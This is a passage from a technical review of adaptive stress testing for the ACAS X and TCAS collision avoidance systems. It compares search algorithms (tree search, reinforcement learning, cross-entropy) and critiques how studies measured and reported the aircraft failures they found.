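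Deep learning found a more likely collision than tree search in all three cases. Much of the gap came from the seeds. The most likely collisions involve almost no sensor error, but every seed produces some, and small errors add up over a long run. Removing these errors from the tree search's paths improved the rewards but did not close the gap. In the case with two pedestrians, the neural network could control each separately, but tree search moved both with one seed, so it could not send one into the car's path while the other walked normally.

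The evidence on speed is weaker. Koren and colleagues concluded that deep learning needed less than one per cent of the simulator steps that tree search did. But they had multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100, to represent the number of searches needed for confidence in the result, and had not done the same for deep learning. Using the average for one search, as the table does, tree search took about 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep learning in two cases, while deep learning took 43 times as many in the third. Even with the multiplication, deep learning used 43 per cent as many steps as tree search in that third case, well above the one per cent claimed. The tree search count also stops at the first collision, whereas the deep learning count covers training until the solution settles.

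The two algorithms also had different information. The neural network received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car, while tree search had only its list of seeds. The study's results therefore reflect this extra information as well as the choice of algorithm. Deep learning can also depend more than tree search on a good miss distance. In Koren and Kochenderfer's harder crossing problem, without a good miss distance, tree search found a failure but deep learning did not.

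### The flight management study

Moss and colleagues tested tree search on the component of a flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. They looked for turns in which the predicted arc length disagreed with the length calculated from the arc's angle and radius. They ran the software 5,000 times with each method, on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles with up to 12 waypoints.

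Besides direct Monte Carlo, Lee and his colleagues tried the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling that repeatedly fits a probability distribution to its most promising samples and draws new samples from that distribution. They also sampled routes from a navigation database, the developers' usual source of tests.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 evaluations | First failure at |
|---|---|---|
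| Navigation database | 0 | none |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

Many of the 4,394 failures arose in the same way, when the simulator generated the same waypoint twice in a row, so they are not all separate faults. The search then kept producing variations on failures it had already found. Its settings encouraged this, because after 5,000 visits the widening rule allowed only about 130 seeds at the root, compared with about 700 under the ACAS X settings, and the search therefore returned to old seeds far more often. The group had also changed the algorithm to insert the best action so far halfway through each rollout, and the reward to favour severe failures as well as likely ones.

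The failures that tree search found were on average about 13 times as likely as those found by direct Monte Carlo. Those found by the cross-entropy method were less likely by a factor of more than 10¹⁶⁰. (Moss and colleagues print a formula for this measure that divides one logarithm by another, but numbers of that size make sense only as ratios of likelihoods.) The result is partly due to their starting the cross-entropy method with waypoints an average of one nautical mile apart instead of 50, which makes near-duplicates common but the whole flight plan extremely improbable. The study shows that tree search worked well on this system, but a different starting distribution for the cross-entropy method might have narrowed the gap.

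### Small drones and learned failure policies

NASA later replaced tree search with proximal policy optimisation, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in its own tests of the ACAS X family. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, written in 2021, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They counted a pass within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically as a failure, and found that the new algorithm performed significantly better than the earlier tree search. This is the most relevant comparison for ACAS X, because the system under test was again a closed program from the same family.

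Lipkis and Agogino (2023) gave more details of the drone tests in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. The adversary set the turning rate, vertical speed and forward acceleration, and the drones obeyed advisories after one second. The trained network produced a failure 97 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how likely those failures are in real flight.

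The network learns a policy, a rule that gives a disturbance for any situation, and can apply what it learned in one encounter to similar ones. Tree search produces a list of seeds that is useful from only one starting position. Covering 100 encounters therefore takes 100 separate searches, and Lipkis and Agogino consider this a large waste of computation because no search uses results from the others.

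Learning such a policy requires more access. NASA's software package for the method, AdaStress, has a "black-box" interface, through which the solver can only set seeds, and a "gray-box" interface, through which it can sample the random variables and choose their values. The interface determines which solvers a tester can use. ACAS X's hidden memory was less of an obstacle than it might seem, because the aircraft's positions and the pilots' commands belong to the surrounding simulator, not the closed program. A tester who can access the simulator's internals has good reason to prefer a learned policy. Seeds and tree search remain useful when a tester can't, or when rewriting a large simulator to expose its variables would take too much work.

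### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) leave the choice of solver open but recommend deep reinforcement learning when there are many variables. The most likely failure the solver finds becomes the starting point for a Markov chain, which makes small random changes to the disturbances. The chain keeps only changes that still end in failure, and accepts less likely ones less often. This produces a sample of failures, and a related calculation estimates their total probability, which tree search alone cannot provide. They tested the method on two simple problems.

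Learned adversaries do not always cause more failures than other search methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with the cross-entropy method. The adversary was a car that had to make the cars behind it crash while staying safe itself. In 1,000 simulations on a road with several lanes, the learned adversary caused an average of 155 crashes and the cross-entropy method 118. With a single-lane line of cars, the learned adversary averaged 104 crashes and the cross-entropy method 528.

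The learned adversary's simulations also took two to three times as long, and the simpler cross-entropy method was faster in both settings. On the multi-lane road, the learned adversary needed about 47 seconds of simulation time per crash, against 19 for the cross-entropy method. Chang's group did not test tree search, and their reward did not favour likely manoeuvres, so the result is only indirect evidence about the search for the most likely failure.

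## What the tests found in ACAS X and TCAS

In tests published in 2020, Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters in which both aircraft used version 0.8.5 of the ACAS Xa prototype. They found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the searches. These may not be the same tests they reported in 2015.

The group sorted the 18 failures by hand into a few types but did not report how many belonged to each. Most of the failures had more than one cause.

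### Crossing during the pilot's delay

Several failures began when the aircraft crossed in altitude just after the first advisory. In the published example, the two aircraft are turning towards each other, which shortens the time available, and aircraft 1 has already changed its vertical speed twice. The rest of the encounter goes as follows:

1. ACAS X tells aircraft 1 to climb while it is still the higher of the two.
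2. The pilot takes five seconds to respond and meanwhile keeps flying as before. The aircraft cross in altitude, which leaves aircraft 1 underneath.
3. The pilot obeys and climbs towards the other aircraft.
4. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot takes another three seconds to respond to that.
5. The near mid-air collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

A late reversal achieves little because the aircraft keeps moving in its original direction for several seconds. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the pilot is instructed to descend at the same rate, it gains 75 feet during the three-second delay and another 39 feet while decelerating at a quarter of *g*. Six seconds after the reversal, it is only about 36 feet lower than if the pilot had ignored the instruction.

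### Fast turns and reckless flying

In another example, one aircraft turns at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descends rapidly. The fast turn quickly shortens the time to closest approach. The aircraft end up almost head-on, ACAS X does not attempt a reversal, and the failure occurs at 48 seconds. Lee and colleagues considered this combination of manoeuvres very unlikely in practice.

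In other failures, the pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the five-second delay before obeying it. ACAS X seemed to resolve most such cases, and usually failed only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive. The group gave no figures for this.

The search also found sudden manoeuvres that left no time for any advisory to work. In these encounters, two aircraft approach in level flight at different altitudes, and just before they pass, one accelerates vertically towards the other. ACAS X could guard against this by alerting earlier, but it would then give more needless alerts. Lee's group thought such manoeuvres were even rarer than the encounter model implies, because real crews would already have received a traffic alert about the other aircraft, and the simulator leaves those alerts out.

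### Three aircraft with contradictory instructions

The searches found failures in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, compared with 18 per cent of two-aircraft encounters. The three-aircraft encounters started from an artificial ring of converging aircraft, and each search had 1,000 iterations instead of 2,000, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure how a third aircraft affects risk.

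The most important of these failures came from how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair separately determines which aircraft will go above the other. Suppose A is to go above both B and C, and B is to go above C. A climbs and C descends. B receives "do not climb" from A and "do not descend" from C, so it stays level while the others go around it.

Because the pairs decide separately, C might instead be told to go above A. The three choices then form a circle in which every aircraft has to stay below one neighbour and above the other, and all three receive contradictory messages. Of the eight ways the three choices can combine, six give a workable order and two give a circle. Circles should be much rarer than two in eight, since aircraft at clearly different altitudes will usually fall into a natural order.

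Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X enforces a coordination message by adding a large penalty to every advisory that would violate it. Two opposite messages therefore penalise both climbing and descending. In the failure the search found, all three aircraft received a special multi-threat advisory with the same vertical rate. The pilots complied, and the aircraft kept converging, with no added vertical separation, until the failure at 38 seconds.

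Lee and colleagues learned from the ACAS X developers that this was a known problem with pairwise coordination, and that both the TCAS and ACAS X teams were working on it. The search had still found a real design problem without guidance on where to look. The result is also more useful than one caused by a reckless manoeuvre, because the pilots followed the system's instructions exactly.

In another three-aircraft failure, the middle aircraft had one aircraft below it and another descending from above. ACAS X scores each advisory by its worst expected outcome across all intruders and selects the one with the best score. This rule helps little when every advisory is bad, and Lee's group was unsure whether any advisory could have resolved the encounter.

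### Running both systems on the same seeds

In 2018, Lee and colleagues introduced differential adaptive stress testing to find ACAS X failures that TCAS would have prevented. These failures matter more than others to someone deciding whether to replace TCAS. The method runs two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X on both aircraft and the other with TCAS. Both copies receive the same random seeds, so the pilots fly identically until the two systems give different advice.

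The search receives a reward when the system under test fails and the baseline does not. The miss distance is d₁ with the system under test and d₂ with the baseline, and the constant reward for a failure is R_E.

| System under test | Baseline | Reward for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Safe | R_E + d₂ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | d₂ − d₁ |
| Safe | Fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The search also receives the logarithms of the probability densities from both simulations, so it still favours likely manoeuvres.

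However, this reward ranks failures by d₂ as well as by likelihood. If the simulator measures distance in feet, a failure in which the baseline keeps the aircraft 700 feet apart earns 100 points more than one in which it keeps them 600 feet apart. As in the original reward, 100 points outweigh an enormous difference in likelihood, so the search may select a far less likely failure, although Lee and colleagues describe its result as the most likely one. Giving every safe outcome with the baseline the same reward would solve this.

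The shared seeds also do not fully control the comparison, because once the aircraft are in different situations, the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two simulations. Some of the difference in outcome may then come from the pilots' own flying rather than the advisories.

### Failures of one system that the other avoided

The group compared a later ACAS X prototype, version 0.10.3, with TCAS II version 7.1. They searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each. Each search took three hours on a single processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours in total. In 2020, Lee and colleagues added the reverse search, with TCAS as the system under test.

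| | ACAS X under test | TCAS under test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths returned | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with a failure | 28 | 39 |
| Starting situations that led to a failure | 10 | 22 |

The 2018 paper has the same counts for ACAS X and does not cover the reverse search.

In one ACAS X failure, the aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issues both a level-off advisory. At that speed, each aircraft covers 350 feet during the pilot's five-second delay and about 300 more while levelling off at a quarter of *g*. They cross in altitude before the advisories can take effect. ACAS X then strengthens both advisories in their original directions, which now bring the aircraft back together. The failure occurs at 40 seconds. With TCAS, the aircraft receive no resolution advisory and pass safely.

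In two other published examples, TCAS prevented the failure by alerting earlier. One involved an aircraft that was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. In the other, two aircraft tightened their turns towards each other, and ACAS X issued instructions to cross in altitude only nine seconds before the failure. Lee and colleagues concluded that ACAS X's later alerting, which avoids many needless alerts, can be a disadvantage at high vertical speeds.

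TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one example, two aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS issues its first advisories just as they cross. Following the advisories brings the aircraft closer together vertically. TCAS reverses the advisories, but the aircraft cross a second time before the pilots respond. The reversed advisories then cause a third crossing, during which the failure occurs at 40 seconds. ACAS X resolves the same encounter by telling the aircraft to cross slightly earlier, without changing that advisory.

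Better tracking in ACAS X may explain part of the difference. One aircraft changes its vertical speed shortly before the first TCAS advisories, and ACAS X estimates that speed with a filter that has smaller errors and less lag than the one in TCAS.

In another TCAS failure, the system initially predicted that two aircraft would pass safely. It cleared its first advisories after their paths crossed horizontally, but the aircraft kept turning and met again. Its second advisories came too late. ACAS X advised one aircraft not to descend and kept the two apart vertically.

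### Whether the counts show that ACAS X is safer

The search found 39 per cent more failure paths for TCAS than for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues said this comparison gave them additional confidence in ACAS X's safety benefit.

The path counts are weak evidence for that. Up to ten paths come from the same starting situation, and they may be small variations on one another. Even if all 67 paths were independent and both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 28 would occur by chance more than one time in five.

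The starting situations are a better unit of comparison. The search found TCAS failures from 22 of them and ACAS X failures from 10. If the starting situations are independent, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20, which is modest evidence that the search finds TCAS failures from more starting situations than ACAS X failures.

But the number of successful searches doesn't measure how often a system fails, because the group chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble. A longer search might also have found more failures for either system. The count gives every failure equal weight, however unlikely the manoeuvres, so a system with failures from fewer starting situations could still be more dangerous if those failures needed only ordinary flying. The large random samples are much better evidence for ACAS X's advantage, because they measure how often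 each system fails.

The differential search is more useful for showing where ACAS X is worse. One replayable encounter is enough to prove that, under the simulator's assumptions, it can fail where TCAS succeeds.

### Sensor errors and real pilots

Those assumptions, including noiseless sensors and pilots who always obey, favour the systems in some ways. The tests also always give both aircraft the same system, although Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. Leaving out traffic alerts has the opposite effect, because it makes reckless manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

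Simulations at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) show how much sensors and pilots can affect collision avoidance. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, Stroeve (2023) compared TCAS II with a development version of ACAS Xa on four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without a collision avoidance system. To test the effect of sensor errors, Stroeve ran each encounter 20 times with different errors.

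When both aircraft flew straight and both pilots responded, ACAS X and TCAS prevented nearly every failure. The hardest set of tests combined turns with changes in vertical speed.

| Conditions in the hardest set | Failures per 1,000 with TCAS | Failures per 1,000 with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors, both pilots respond | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Sensor errors, both pilots respond | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Sensor errors, one pilot never responds | about 33 | about 40 |

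ACAS Xa had 38 per cent fewer failures than TCAS with perfect sensors, but only 13 per cent fewer with sensor errors. Lee's group compared the systems only with perfect sensors, which may have favoured ACAS X.

Whether a pilot followed advisories mattered far more than which system the aircraft used. In this set, ACAS Xa also did worse than TCAS when one pilot never responded, but it did better in the straight encounters and in those with only vertical changes. Stroeve also cites a 2022 validation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. In that validation, ACAS Xa's safety advantage over TCAS was 16 to 24 per cent when pilots followed advisories and 47 per cent when one pilot did not. Whether unresponsive pilots reduce ACAS Xa's advantage therefore depends on the encounters tested.

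Pilots often don't follow advisories. In US radar data from 2008 to 2016, excluding parallel approaches, pilots near 20 large airports followed only 62 per cent of initial climb and descend advisories. A European study of 1,176 advisories found that eight seconds after an initial advisory, 10 per cent of pilots had either not responded or gone the wrong way, rising to 27 per cent for climb and descend advisories. In a survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it.

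A slow response can even be worse than none. Stroeve's later paper, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, describes an encounter between two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa. If both pilots respond normally, the aircraft pass 659 feet apart vertically. If one pilot ignores the advisories, they pass 450 feet apart. But if that pilot responds slowly, ACAS Xa reverses the advisory just as the pilot starts to obey the first one, and a near mid-air collision results. Lee's group found similar failures, in which a sensible advisory had become harmful by the time the pilot acted on it.

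Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa may be too finely tuned to the models its designers used to evaluate it. Its failure rate rose more than TCAS's when the simulations included altitude errors directly rather than adding them to the results afterwards, as validation studies usually do. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations do not test it. The NLR encounters also gave unusual manoeuvres more weight than they have in real traffic, and Stroeve drew no final conclusion about which system is better.

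Adaptive stress testing could also search for harmful combinations of sensor errors and pilot delays if a tester added these to the simulator at random. Lee and colleagues mentioned this as a possible extension. It would require realistic probabilities for each kind of pilot response, because otherwise the search would return cases in which pilots ignore every advisory.

### How the developers used the findings

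Lee's group was part of the ACAS X team and reported its results to the developers. This exchange led to the tests' 2018 penalty for manoeuvring hard against an advisory.

Lee and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which led to its acceptance by RTCA. In 2018, Lee and colleagues called the differential method one of the tools the FAA used for safety validation. Both claims come from people involved in the work, and neither paper identifies a change made to ACAS X because of a failure the search found.

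Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month period in which the developers alternated between simulating ACAS X and adjusting it. They also give examples of flight tests that led to changes, including updates to the traffic alerts and tracking software. They mention adaptive stress testing as a way to find weaknesses but do not connect it to any particular change.

Searching the same starting situations again after each revision would directly test the revision's effect. Lee's group proposed differential testing partly for this purpose, with the old version as the baseline. But their published comparison was with TCAS, and they did not report whether ACAS X version 0.10.3 fixed the 18 two-aircraft failures found in version 0.8.5.
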